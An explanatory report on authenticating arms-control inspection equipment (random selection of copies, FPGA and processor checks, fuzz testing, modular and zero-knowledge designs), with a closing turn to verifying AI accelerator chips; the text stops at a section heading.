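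Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should settle procedures and define their terms in detail before any visit, so that inspectors do not have to negotiate when they arrive. This would help with rivals too, since a written right of access does not depend on the host's goodwill. But the host must first agree to such rights, and its safety and security regulators may have to approve each one.

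### Trust is not confidence

The exercises left the partners unsure what the inspectors had meant by "high confidence". In 2009 both teams reported high confidence despite what they called obvious weaknesses in the technology and procedures. The teams also became friendlier as the days went by, and the 2010 paper warned that inspectors needed to keep a professional distance.

Researchers at King's College London, who helped study the question, used "confidence" for a judgement based on evidence and "trust" for a belief about the other side's intentions. Trust does not ensure that states can detect cheating. Rivals need confidence that they would catch it, which they can have even if they distrust each other.

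From 2013 the partners and King's College ran six exercises for students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. The organisers varied the technical information and the human factors, and used questionnaires, interviews and observation to see how the students' assessments changed. They were still analysing the data in April 2015, so that month's working paper gives no results from the students.

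In the partners' own exercises, inspectors' confidence rose when they could isolate the weapon and watch it continuously, when they understood the site's daily routine, and when the host went out of its way to help. It fell when the host's information was vague or inconsistent. The partners saw a danger in this, because inspectors may find a familiar and consistent host easier to trust and mistake that feeling for evidence. Of the conditions that raised confidence, only isolating the weapon and watching it continuously would be hard for a charming but dishonest host to exploit.

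The partners recommended that both sides first specify in full what data the equipment would collect, what analysis it would perform, and every detail of its hardware and software. The equipment should do only what both sides had agreed. The partners still believed that joint design could help, but they called authenticating equipment, and protecting it afterwards, "elaborate and time-consuming". At a London workshop in December 2011, delegates from 12 non-nuclear states and the United States had widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technical development.

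### Later attempts

Britain and Norway later worked with Sweden and the United States in a group called the Quad. In 2017 the four countries held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air force base, where inspectors again practised monitoring a simulated nuclear weapon. The exercise involved more governments than the earlier ones, but they were all on good terms, so it did little to address the objection that the partners were friendly.

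Norwegian researchers also continued to study the barrier. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, examined its method for detecting plutonium and checking the isotope ratio. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel. Both papers help establish whether the calculation gives the right answer, but not whether a rival's box is actually performing it.

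*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles the secret measurements and the monitor supply the firmware that runs on it, instead of the two sides building everything together. Each side also brings its own separate unit for receiving the result, which is not secret. The host would be confident that the hardware contained no hidden transmitter, and the monitor would be confident that the firmware contained no instruction to cheat.

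The idea exists only on paper, but it is the closest of these designs to an AI chip that one state possesses and another helps to program. Each side must check the other's half, and the monitor's job is harder. The host can read every bit of the monitor's firmware and confirm that an identical file is on the device. The monitor has no comparable way to read a circuit board, and taking apart the one in use may destroy it or expose the host's secrets. Its best evidence may have to come from taking apart another board that is supposed to be the same.

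## How does choosing at random among copies help both sides?

The monitor can learn about the board in use by taking apart a spare, but only if the host could not predict which board would be the spare. Otherwise the host could keep an unaltered board for the examiners and put a rigged one in the machine. Choosing at random makes the prediction impossible. The 1990 nuclear test rules used the same idea, with the monitor supplying the duplicates and the host choosing between them. For warheads, the host is expected to supply the equipment, so the monitor would choose.

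*Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) assumes that the monitor may never analyse a machine that has measured a warhead. An unused copy holds no warhead secrets, so the inspectors can take it home.

### The six steps

In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos built a full procedure around this:

1. The parties develop the detector jointly, and each keeps a reference copy.
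2. The host certifies several finished copies.
3. The monitor chooses one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any left over go into storage under both parties' seals, as spares.
4. The monitor's engineers examine the copies they took home.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

Joint design and certification reassure the host, because it has already approved whichever copy the monitor picks. The monitor gains confidence from the joint design, the random choice, the examination at home and the joint test. The joint test may add little, because MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of the tests a host could allow. The examination at home therefore has to provide most of the evidence.

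Choosing at random resolves the dispute over who inspects last by giving each side different copies to inspect. The host gets the last private inspection of the copy that will be placed beside its warhead, and the monitor gets the same for copies that were just as likely to be chosen.

### The odds of getting away with it

Suppose the host presents N copies and has secretly altered m of them. The monitor uses one and examines s of the others, and its examiners never miss an alteration. The host's cheating succeeds only if the copy in use is altered and every copy examined is honest. The probability is:

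(m/N) × C(N − m, s) / C(N − 1, s)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction m/N is the chance that an altered copy goes into use. The rest of the formula is the chance that the monitor then examines only unaltered copies, since N − 1 copies remain and N − m of them are unaltered.

Take ten copies, of which the monitor examines three. If the host has altered two, there is a 2 in 10 chance that one of them goes into use. Eight of the remaining nine copies are honest. There are 56 ways to choose three copies from eight and 84 ways to choose three from nine, so the host's chance of success is 2/10 × 56/84, or about 13%. No other number of altered copies gives it a better chance:

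| Copies altered | Host cheats undetected | Monitor finds an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% |

In the remaining cases, the altered copies go into storage and the cheating achieves nothing. With two altered copies, the host is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. These odds should deter a state that values the agreement, though perhaps not one already thinking of leaving it.

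Examining more copies helps only up to a point, because the host can always alter a single copy and hope that the monitor picks it for use. That works one time in N, however many of the other copies the monitor examines. With ten copies, examining five brings the host's best chance down to 10%, and examining all nine of the others would not lower it further. Making more copies without examining more of them also helps little. With 20 copies and three examined, the host's best chance is still nearly 12%, and the monitor would have to examine ten to bring it down to 5%. With only two copies, one used and one examined, the formula gives 50%, the same chance as under the nuclear test rules.

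A host that wanted to cheat repeatedly would face worse odds if the monitor chose again from new copies before each inspection. It would succeed twice in a row less than 2% of the time. But if the same machine were used for a whole dismantlement programme, a host that got lucky once could cheat on every warhead.

### When the examiners miss something

No real examination is perfect. Brotz proposes measuring an examination method's accuracy by trying it on both deliberately modified and unmodified designs. This shows how often examiners catch a real change and how often they correctly pass an unmodified copy.

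Suppose the examiners recognise an altered copy only half the time. If the host has altered two copies and one is in use, there is a 3 in 9 chance that the monitor examines the other, and then a 1 in 2 chance that it notices nothing. The host's chance of success rises from 13.3% to 16.7%:

2/10 × (6/9 + 3/9 × 1/2) = 16.7%

The host can do better still by altering more copies, because each one is now less likely to give it away. These are its best choices, again with ten copies and three examined:

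| Chance of recognising an altered copy | Host's best number to alter | Host cheats undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 14% |
| 50% | 5 | 23% |
| 10% | 10 | 73% |

If the examiners recognise fewer than one altered copy in four, the host does best to alter all ten. Choosing at random then adds no protection, because the monitor gets an altered machine whichever copy it picks.

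Even these figures overstate the monitor's chance of catching the change, because they treat each examination as independent. The same engineers would probably use the same tools on all three copies, so if they could not recognise an alteration in one, they would miss it in the others. If there were a 50% chance that their methods could not detect a particular alteration at all, a host that made it in every copy would succeed 50% of the time, rather than 23%.

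Examiners could also flag honest copies by mistake. If they did this to one honest copy in 20, examining three would produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. An innocent host would then face accusations about as often as the best cheat would succeed against perfect examiners. Electronic parts can differ for innocent reasons, such as a manufacturer changing a component between batches. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) calls for documentation that includes every component's lot number and production run, which would help the parties explain such differences.

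If the monitor finds an alteration, it might also be hard to prove that the host made it. The monitor has had the copy alone in its laboratory, so the host can claim that the monitor did it. The two sides could open a spare from joint storage together, but if the host altered only two copies out of ten, the spare will probably be unaltered. The monitor's examination may therefore convince its own government but nobody else.

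### An altered copy and a flawed design

Random selection works by exposing differences between copies, or between a copy and the agreed design. It does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares and that the examiners cannot recognise.

Choosing at random doesn't expose a flaw that every copy shares. If both parties approve a commercial processor with a hidden, undocumented function for the detector, all ten copies will contain it. The monitor could take three home, compare them with the drawings and the reference copy, and find a perfect match, because the reference copy has the same flaw. Examining a hundred copies would give the same result. Under the formula, the host almost never succeeds when it alters most of the copies, but that result depends on examiners being able to recognize an alteration.

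Brotz distinguishes two kinds of comparison that help explain this. In an exact comparison, the examiner checks an item against a trusted reference, such as by confirming that two software files match bit for bit. This can be very reliable, but it misses any flaw the item shares with the reference. In a functional comparison, the examiner works out what a design does and checks whether it does everything the parties agreed and nothing more. This can reveal a flaw in the reference itself, but the result is less certain, and in many cases the tools do not yet exist.

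A monitor would therefore need to study the shared design for hidden functions before it could rely on comparing copies. Of the six steps, joint development offers the best opportunity to do this, because the monitor can still object to a part it does not understand. The host would likewise need to check the design for leaks. If the monitor's designers hid a leak in it and the host's experts miss it, the host will certify every copy with the leak in it.

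Inspectors could learn only a limited amount by sampling a fleet of AI chips, because the same flawed firmware version can run on all of them.

### Switches that wait for a signal

A copy taken home may contain a hidden switch. Geelhood and colleagues wrote their guidelines partly for equipment that Russia was to build for its own plutonium store at Mayak, where American monitors would have to rely on it. They worried that the trigger for such a switch would look like normal operation, such as holding a button down for a certain time or leaving a certain interval between two presses. A container's weight or the number in its bar code could also be the trigger.

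In its own laboratory, the monitor can spend months looking for such a switch by reading the software and tracing the circuits, whereas during an inspection in the host's building it might have only hours under supervision. Measuring test sources is no more likely to reveal the switch in the laboratory than in the host's building.

### Who really makes the choice?

The formula assumes that every copy is equally likely to be chosen. People are poor at choosing at random, and a host can exploit this. Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist, Todd Conklin, and drew on research into stage magic, where performers "force" a spectator to pick a particular card while making the choice seem free.

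A host could also steer the inspectors' choice through ordinary practical constraints. Inspectors short of time may take the copies that are easiest to reach, or the two with the longest power cords, then make up sensible reasons for their choice and believe them. If the arrangement of the room leads inspectors to use one copy a third of the time, the host can alter only that copy and succeed a third of the time. In those cases, every copy the monitor takes home will be unaltered.

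The host could also let the inspectors choose freely and then swap what they chose. People often fail to notice a change when they are distracted, and most overestimate their ability to spot one. Hauck and colleagues suggest that a fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake could provide the distraction.

Most of their remedies are cheap:

- Inspectors use dice, a coin or a random number generator.
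- They choose all the copies they need as a group, and only afterwards decide which one to use and which to take home.
- They put each copy into a tamper-indicating container as soon as they have chosen it.
- No inspector makes the decision alone, and occasionally the group switches the copies' roles at the last minute.

Somebody also has to supply dice or a random number generator, so a suspicious party may want a method that relies on neither side's device. With ten copies numbered 0 to 9, each side could secretly write down a digit, and both could then reveal their digits together. The last digit of the sum would be the number of the copy to use. As long as one side picked its digit at random and kept it secret until then, the other could not steer the result. This would also protect the host, because a monitor that had planted something in one copy during joint construction could not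 ask for that copy.

### Custody after the choice

Choosing at random shows, at best, that the copies were probably the same at that moment, and they then go to different places. For this reason, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, reject the common view of the method as a "panacea". Random selection gives the monitor more time and better access to examine its copy, but it also requires the monitor to know that nobody has changed either copy since the selection.

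The machine chosen for use is harder to protect than the copies the monitor examines, because it stays in the host's building. Suppose the host has a 20% chance of defeating the seals and replacing a part unnoticed. It can then present ten unaltered copies, let the monitor examine as many as it likes, and tamper with the machine in use afterwards. That gives the host a better chance than the 13% it could get by altering copies beforehand. Examining more copies would not help the monitor, because they would all be unaltered.

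In their slides, MacArthur and colleagues call the selection itself "the tip of the iceberg". The copies going home need protection too, because a host that has altered some of them may try to substitute unaltered ones before they leave the country. The host, for its part, must guard every certified copy until the monitor chooses, to be sure that nobody has touched any of them.

The timing of the examination also matters. If the parties inspect the warhead before the examination is finished, the monitor may discover an altered copy only after the host has dismantled the warhead. If they wait for the results, the chosen machine spends longer under seal in the host's building, which gives the host more time to work on the seals. Under the nuclear test rules, the host could examine one set of cables and then inspect the set chosen for use, without damaging it, to confirm that both were built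 the same way. A similar check on a detector could reduce the timing problem, but it would have to take place before the detector went near a warhead, and it would reveal only differences visible without taking the detector apart.

### Cost, modules and the lack of a trial

Ten copies of a plutonium detector would be expensive to build, guard and ship. MacArthur and colleagues therefore suggested in 2010 that the parties select modules instead of whole machines. Their example is a neutron detector made from six polyethylene slabs, with a germanium detector underneath. Slabs are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home. Small size mattered more than simplicity, because the monitoring party could examine a fairly complicated module given enough time in its own laboratory. But inspectors could lose track of modules that were too small.

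Choosing among modules also changes the host's odds of cheating undetected. Suppose the host provides 12 slabs, and the monitor uses six in the machine and examines the other six perfectly. A host that needs only one altered slab in the machine has a 50% chance of getting it there undetected, but a host that needs three has about a 9% chance. Selection by module therefore works best where no single part can determine the result. That may be true of the slabs, but a single processor board usually can determine the result, so the parties would still need many duplicate boards.

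Geelhood and colleagues point out that designing, building and authenticating equipment are all paid for from the same limited budget. They argue that if the monitor cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be far cheaper to take the host's word for what is in the containers.

In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues acknowledged that selection and custody, taken to extremes, could be "cumbersome and expensive", and that nobody had properly explored how much confidence the extra expense would add. They wrote that random selection was often invoked but "the operational practicalities are not well understood". They also assumed that both parties were committed to the agreement. The odds of catching an altered copy do not depend on the host's goodwill, but an uncooperative host could obstruct the procedure by producing too few copies, objecting to letting them leave or disputing every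 difference the monitor found. Rivals would have to agree on the number of copies, the shipping rules and the consequences of a mismatch before they built anything.

Later work focused more on joint development than on random choice. NNSA (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, describes 15 years of verification research with Britain. At a 2014 workshop at Sandia, experts from the two countries discussed at length how joint development could make authentication possible. The countries were also jointly developing a radiation detector, the Portal Monitor for Arms Control, meant to satisfy both host and monitor. But they are allies with a legal agreement that lets them share nuclear secrets. In an earlier exercise, Britain and Norway let inspectors swap modules, but the teams only pretended to authenticate the equipment. Nobody appears to have run the full six steps with altered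 copies hidden among unaltered ones, so the detection rates in the calculations above remain assumptions.

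## How do inspectors check the processor inside a measuring device?

Choosing at random among copies protects the monitor only if its inspectors can recognise an altered copy, and they are most likely to miss changes to the processor. The processor is usually the most complex part of the device, and its behaviour depends on a stored program that isn't visible from outside and that a host can change without altering the wiring. Brotz notes that inspectors can check the construction of simple equipment by eye or with X-rays, but need other methods for programmable parts.

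Inspectors have so far avoided the difficulty of checking a processor by using very simple instruments. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that only one radiation detector, a neutron counter built by Sandia, had ever been used under a nuclear weapons treaty. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used it to tell a permitted missile with one warhead from a banned missile with three. Under New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons, they used it to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

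New START inspectors mainly confirmed that that counter responded to a test source, and did little or nothing to look for tampering in its software, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The host stored the equipment between uses and could partly dismantle it for up to eight hours with an inspector present. A device that confirms the presence of a warhead would have to do much more than count neutrons, and would need a more complicated processor.

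### From a list of functions to a working chip

Brotz's method begins with a written list of every function the device may have. If the list is complete, the agreement forbids anything else the device can do. Designers turn the list into a working circuit in stages, and inspectors compare each stage with the one before. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that the buyer configures after purchase, the comparisons are:

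| What the inspectors examine | What they compare it with | Example of a change they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit description, written in a specialised language | The agreed list of functions | An extra function that stores readings |
| Netlist, a list of logic elements and their connections | The circuit description | Logic added by the design software |
| Bitstream, the file that configures the chip | The netlist | A connection moved to another place |
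| File loaded on the device | The approved bitstream | A different file |

The first three comparisons are functional, which makes them harder, and the last is exact. Inspectors therefore do the hard comparisons only once for each design, and can then check before every inspection that the device still holds the approved file. Ordinary software goes through similar stages, from source code to the compiled program.

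Each comparison is the inspectors' only chance to catch a change made at that stage. If they miss an extra function in the netlist, the flawed netlist becomes the reference for the bitstream, and every later comparison will match. They could compare the finished device directly with the original list, but Brotz expects that to be harder and less certain. He suggests that two organisations work together, one developing equipment and the other running blind tests on it. Rivals could start this work with harmless designs long before they had a treaty.

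*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation by Sandia and Britain's weapons laboratory AWE, adds that nobody must alter the system while it is running. Inspectors therefore have to consider the loading of the bitstream, the measurement and the shutdown, as well as the design.

### Choosing a processor with less to hide

The same presentation compares three kinds of processor by cost and by "extraneous functionality", meaning abilities the device does not need. A custom chip can be limited to one job but is expensive. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many unneeded abilities in which someone could hide a cheat. An FPGA falls between the two on both measures.

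Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, proposed grouping the possible checks by purpose and rating each for its value and cost, which would help inspectors spend a limited budget sensibly. But their presentation and Brotz's later paper only explain how to evaluate the checks. Neither reports scores, so they do not establish which processor inspectors could authenticate best.

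Most designers of information barriers have said they wanted simplicity, but few have achieved it. In a survey of earlier systems, Kütt and Glaser describe an American machine with five computers, developed to support the Trilateral Initiative, and a successor that ran a version of Windows XP. Their own first barrier, built in 2015, used mostly open-source software, but its processor, FPGA bitstream and main board circuit were proprietary. The British-Norwegian barrier came closer, with a small 8-bit processor and published software and circuit diagrams.

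Buying a simple detector has also become harder. Polack and colleagues say that a commercial detector with limited functions might have been acceptable for sensitive measurements around 2000, but that most now come with smartphone connections and wireless data transfer.

Designers can also make software easier to read. Vavrek and colleagues list recommendations from earlier work, including using the programming language C instead of the more complex C++, formatting source code strictly and proving mathematically what a program does. If the software has few functions and complete documentation, an examiner has a good chance of noticing code that serves no agreed purpose. But documentation can't reveal a change that the host makes only to the device, and a published design may still include a proprietary commercial chip.

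### Checking a configurable chip

Using an FPGA helps the monitor because the chip's manufacturer would struggle to plant a cheat meant for a warhead detector. The manufacturer sells the FPGA as a general grid of logic and usually can't know that a particular chip will end up in such a device. The buyer supplies the circuit later as a bitstream, which both parties can examine.

*FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), a report by Sandia and AWE, focuses on inspectors who must gain confidence in equipment supplied by the host. It suggests that its conclusions will probably also help a host certify equipment supplied by the inspectors.

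The main practical obstacle is the design software, often proprietary, that turns the circuit description into the bitstream. An examiner who has approved the description still has to establish that the software added nothing. Slides from Graf (2025) describe a commercial tool that checks for such additions by comparing the circuit description with the physical netlist, and that netlist with the bitstream. If the tool works as described, it covers two of the comparisons that Brotz wanted, but the slides are the vendor's account of its own product.

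Inspectors also need to know that the approved design is running. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* describes a small verifier circuit included in the bitstream. The FPGA and an outside unit use a shared key to set the starting state of matching sequence generators. While the approved configuration is running, both produce the same sequence, so the outside unit can check the FPGA without reading out its configuration. A host might try to copy the verifier circuit into an altered design, so the protection depends on how closely the circuit is tied to the rest of the chip.

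A third check tests the FPGA only through its inputs and outputs. Hurd and Ott, in *FPGA Authentication*, replaced the radioactive source, neutron detectors and amplifiers with a cheap single-board computer. It simulated a source moving past two detectors and sent the resulting signals to the FPGA system, updated every tenth of a second. Testers could vary the source's speed and path, including in ways that would be difficult with real equipment. This method is good at finding mistakes but, like other performance tests, it could miss a hidden switch.

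All these checks concern the circuit that the user puts into the FPGA. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* distinguishes that circuit from the manufacturer's silicon, and notes that checking the silicon raises the same problems as checking a custom chip. ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, reports that FPGAs have about a billion transistors and are largely opaque (ISI 2015). To check the silicon, inspectors would need to image it or find other evidence about it.

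ISI's *BRACE* project addresses undocumented features of FPGAs that an attacker could use as hardware trojans. Even good images of the chip could miss these because they do not show what the bitstream makes the chip do, and existing design checks look for trojans only in the circuit the bitstream describes. The project proposes looking for undocumented operating modes before loading a bitstream and monitoring the chip's control inputs afterwards. This could stop an attacker from using those modes, but only if examiners find them first.

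### A computer older than the agreement

Kütt and Glaser built their second barrier around an Apple IIe from the early 1980s to avoid modern chips. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a billion-transistor FPGA has more than 200,000 times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other microprocessor is better understood at that level.

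They argue that the processor's age makes a deliberately planted flaw implausible. A designer in the 1970s would have had to hide a flaw that went unnoticed for over forty years and worked against detectors and software that did not yet exist. The processor's low speed also leaves little capacity for a complicated hidden program. Their own program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 more for its data.

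The Apple had enough computing power for the measurement. Kütt and Glaser added two circuit cards, one to supply high voltage to a gamma-ray detector and one to turn the detector's pulses into numbers. Processing one gamma ray takes about 50 millionths of a second. At 2,000 gamma rays a second, roughly the rate they expect in an inspection, the computer collects the 262,144 required for the measurement in a little over two minutes.

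It sorts them by energy into 256 channels, merges those into 12 broad bins and compares the bins with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine:

χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (M − T)² / T

M is the number of counts in a bin for the object under inspection, and T is the number in the same bin of the template. If T is 10,000 and M is 10,300, that bin adds 9 to the total. A small total means the two objects look alike.

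In their test, Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the genuine object and the same cobalt with a weak caesium source as the false one. They measured each 150 times. A threshold of 100 clearly separated the two groups, although they chose that number arbitrarily and would leave the real one to negotiators. Their detector performed essentially the same as a modern one.

The experiment showed that an old computer can do the calculation. An examiner could find a cheat in 4,000 bytes of code far more easily than in a copy of Windows. But Kütt and Glaser did not check that the chip in the Apple was a genuine 6502. A host could put a modern chip in an old package, and even a genuine 6502 might be new, since a manufacturer still makes them. They left checking the chip to future work, and suggested comparing X-ray images with the known circuit or confirming the age of the parts.

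Components other than the 6502 could also be rigged, such as the commercial converter on the card that digitises the detector's pulses and the commercial power module on the high-voltage card. The template, which would be secret for a real warhead, also has to be stored. Kütt and Glaser were considering punched cards for this, so that inspectors could see that nobody had altered the program or the template.

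### Repeating a secret series of random tests

Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering without examining the parts at all. Their method comes from fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it crashes. Differential fuzz testing gives the same random inputs to two versions and compares the outputs. Here, the two versions are the same detector before and after the host has had it:

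1. The monitor runs the detector with a series of random settings, records the results and keeps the series secret.
2. The host takes the detector for certification, and may tamper with it.
3. Both sides use it for the inspection.
4. The host gives it back straight away, so that it has no chance to undo any tampering.
5. The monitor runs the same series again and looks for differences.

The comparison covers the whole device, including hardware, firmware and borrowed software. This is useful because a host might be able to cheat without changing the program that inspectors are most likely to check. In both trial attacks, the researchers replaced functions in a widely used mathematical library and left the measurement program unchanged, so the program's digital fingerprint would still have matched.

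Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector gives slightly different results each time. For each pair of measurements, the researchers therefore averaged this quantity over the detector's 1,024 energy channels:

(first count − second count)² / (first count + second count)

The average should be close to 1 if the two measurements differ only by chance. A channel that recorded 400 gamma rays the first time and 460 the second would contribute about 4.2.

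In the first attack, the host removes a tenth of a weapon's nuclear material and programs the detector to duplicate 10% of the gamma rays it records between 2 and 3 pm on the day of the inspection. The researchers ran 100 tests of 30 seconds each, setting the detector's clock to random times between 1 and 4 pm. With the altered software, 38 of the 100 results exceeded the alarm threshold of 2, while none did with the unaltered software.

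In the second attack, which had no timetable, the altered software counted the gamma rays in each measurement and added or deleted some to bring the total closer to the expected number. Random changes to the detector's amplification and pulse width shifted the true total, which exposed the software's corrections in 70 of 100 tests. The unaltered detector gave one false alarm, possibly because it had just been switched on. The researchers had to raise the threshold to 4 for this trial, probably because the detector's response had drifted. They admit that they set it in a "somewhat ad-hoc" way, whereas a treaty would need a threshold fixed beforehand.

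Both attacks were easy to trigger. The first had a one-hour window in a three-hour range, so about a third of the random times fell within it. Suppose the host instead made the attack run only during a three-minute window, and only when one detector setting was within the tenth of its range that the parties would use for the inspection. One random test in 600 would meet both conditions, and 100 tests would have about a 15% chance of triggering the attack at least once.

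A host could also program an attack to start only when the software detects uranium or plutonium. The researchers tested with caesium, which would never have triggered such an attack. They compare this with Volkswagen's use of software to cheat on emissions tests for its diesel cars. Testing with uranium or plutonium would help, but it would be harder to do.

The method also requires the equipment to be free of cheats when it is first tested. It suits equipment that the monitor supplies and the host later handles, as under New START. If the host built the detector with the cheat already in it, the results of both series of tests would match. The monitor would need a trusted reference copy to compare it with, and copies without the cheat would have to be similar enough not to cause false alarms.

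Vavrek and colleagues expect the method to have limited use for information barriers, because these reduce a measurement to one to six bits. An alteration that adds 10% to a gamma-ray count is obvious in a 1,024-channel spectrum but may not change whether a green light comes on. The method is therefore weakest for the devices that are hardest to inspect in other ways because of their secrecy.

### Dividing the device into modules

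If inspectors can't fully trust a processor, they can limit the information it receives or the functions it controls. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) proposed an arrangement that lets one party trust a module supplied by the other, even when the module contains complex programmable parts. They thought this might be a "major breakthrough" after about thirty years of research.

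Polack and colleagues worked out a design of this kind in more detail. They divided a radiation detector into six types of module: power supply, detector, signal processing, histogram builder, processor and output. Each has a simple job, so inspectors can feed it a known input and check what comes out. Signals travel only forwards, so the processor can't send instructions back to the detector.

The most important safeguard is the histogram builder, which sorts the radiation signals into a small number of bins before the processor receives anything. People would set the boundaries between bins with physical switches, so no program could change them. The processor would then receive only a few totals, which would give it much less information for recognising a particular warhead or test source. One Sandia system already analyses just 16 channels, although it first records 1,024. Polack and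 colleagues had not yet worked out how few channels other measurements would need.

The host and the monitoring party could also supply alternate modules in the chain, so that each would control what went into the other's modules and what came out. An American project to build a radiation monitor for doorways had already used separate sealed modules, with two-layer circuit boards that inspectors could examine by eye or X-ray.

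This arrangement would stop the processor from switching the detector into a different mode, but not from giving a false answer. A rigged program could ignore the histogram and always report a pass. The host might also hide a trigger in the few totals that get through, perhaps by placing a small extra source beside the container. Inspectors would still have to test the processor with known histograms and read its program. In 2020 the design was "notional", and Polack and colleagues said they had yet to test its benefits.

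### Doing without the computer

Some researchers have tried to avoid processing secret data at all. In a zero-knowledge measurement, the inspector learns that an object matches a reference but nothing else about it. A Princeton proposal uses detectors that record neutrons as bubbles. Before the inspection, the host loads each detector with the reverse of the pattern that a real warhead should make. Measuring the warhead fills in the gaps and leaves a featureless image, which the inspector can safely see.

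At the 2015 meeting in Beijing, Marleau asked how the inspector would know that a relevant measurement had taken place. The host owns the loaded detector, the object and the result. It could load a flat pattern in advance and stop any radiation from reaching the detector, and the image would look just as convincing. As a partial answer, Marleau suggested that the host present several loaded detectors and several objects, and that the inspector choose which to pair. Any detector would then have to work with any object. But the inspector would still need to know that one of the objects is a genuine warhead.

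Marleau (2025) says in *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the Princeton method and a similar one from MIT replace a digital information barrier with a physical one. The host has to hide the loaded pattern in the Princeton method and a set of metal foils in the MIT method, which makes authentication harder.

His own devices contain no stored secret. A single detector sits inside a rotating mask, and each half of the mask has openings where the other half is solid. The parties place two objects on opposite sides of the mask. When the mask blocks radiation from part of one object, it lets radiation through from the same part of the other. The total radiation reaching the detector stays constant, apart from random variation, if the objects are identical, but rises and falls as the mask turns if they differ.

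The inspectors may open the device and examine the detector, electronics, motor and mask while the host watches. The procedure uses one simple counter instead of computers and data analysis. To test the counter, the inspectors choose a distance for a known neutron source and a position for the mask, then check whether the reading is right. They then set upper and lower limits for the real measurement. An alarm shows if the count goes outside these limits, but the inspectors don't see the count.

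A small part of the old problem remains because the counter's reading is visible during the test but hidden during the inspection, when a rigged counter might never raise the alarm. Inspectors could rule that out much more easily for a counter than for a computer. The secrecy is also limited. If the detector is large compared with the shadow that one part of the mask casts on it, the count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the openings pass. Those fluctuations could reveal some design information if someone saved the data from many measurements.

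In August 2025 Marleau's team tried neutron and gamma-ray versions at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The team measured two assemblies made to resemble nuclear explosives, without the high explosive or electrical parts, and reported that both versions could confirm a match and detect a difference. With only two objects, the team presumably got one of those results by using its planned fallback of combining two measurements of one object as if they came from a pair. The tests were much closer to a real inspection than the laboratory tests with cobalt, but they tested the measurement more than its resistance to cheating by the host.

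### Is authentication still an open problem?

Vavrek and colleagues called authentication "an open problem in arms control" in April 2024. The United States and its three Quad partners had tried out part of it in June 2022 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes how the partners used inspector-supplied equipment and studied how the host's certification affected the inspectors' confidence in the equipment's data. The equipment was Sandia's wired Chain of Custody Item Monitor, an electronic seal for containers. Although the design was American, one of the other three countries supplied the monitor to Y-12, so it arrived as foreign equipment.

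The demonstration combined host and inspector procedures in a working weapons plant, which laboratory tests of chips do not do. But the four governments were friendly, and a seal performs a simpler function than a device that confirms warheads.

The 2024 judgement still looks right for any device that depends on a modern processor. Graf's tool may help inspectors trace a design into an FPGA, but it doesn't check the silicon itself. Marleau's latest work is the best evidence against that judgement, because it largely removes the processor and lets inspectors look inside the device. This works because comparing two objects takes only a counter and a pair of limits, but many other measurements need more calculation.

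The random tests at least produced detection rates, but the same team designed both the attacks and the method for finding them. In a stronger trial, an independent team would do the tampering, as in the blind tests that Brotz suggested.

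## Can a rival confirm that an AI chip matches an agreed design?

Inspectors have struggled to authenticate radiation detectors that are far simpler than an AI accelerator. According to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, manufacturers can fit more than 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large accelerator, would hold 80 billion. At one second per transistor, an examiner would need just over an hour to check the Apple processor Kütt and Glaser used and about 2,500 years to check the accelerator.

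Joint design is also harder for AI chips than for the detector that Britain and Norway could each build from shared drawings. The company that designs an accelerator treats the design as a trade secret and sends it to a factory, usually owned by another company. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that most chip designers gave up their own advanced factories because of the enormous cost. Only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, so a government with a complete set of drawings could not simply build its own copy. It could keep a finished chip as a reference, but that chip would come from the same factory and might have the same flaw.

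Random selection carries over better to AI chips, because a host with 100,000 accelerators could give up 300 for inspection and lose only 0.3% of its fleet, though the monitor would still have to recognise an altered chip.

### What electron microscopes have found

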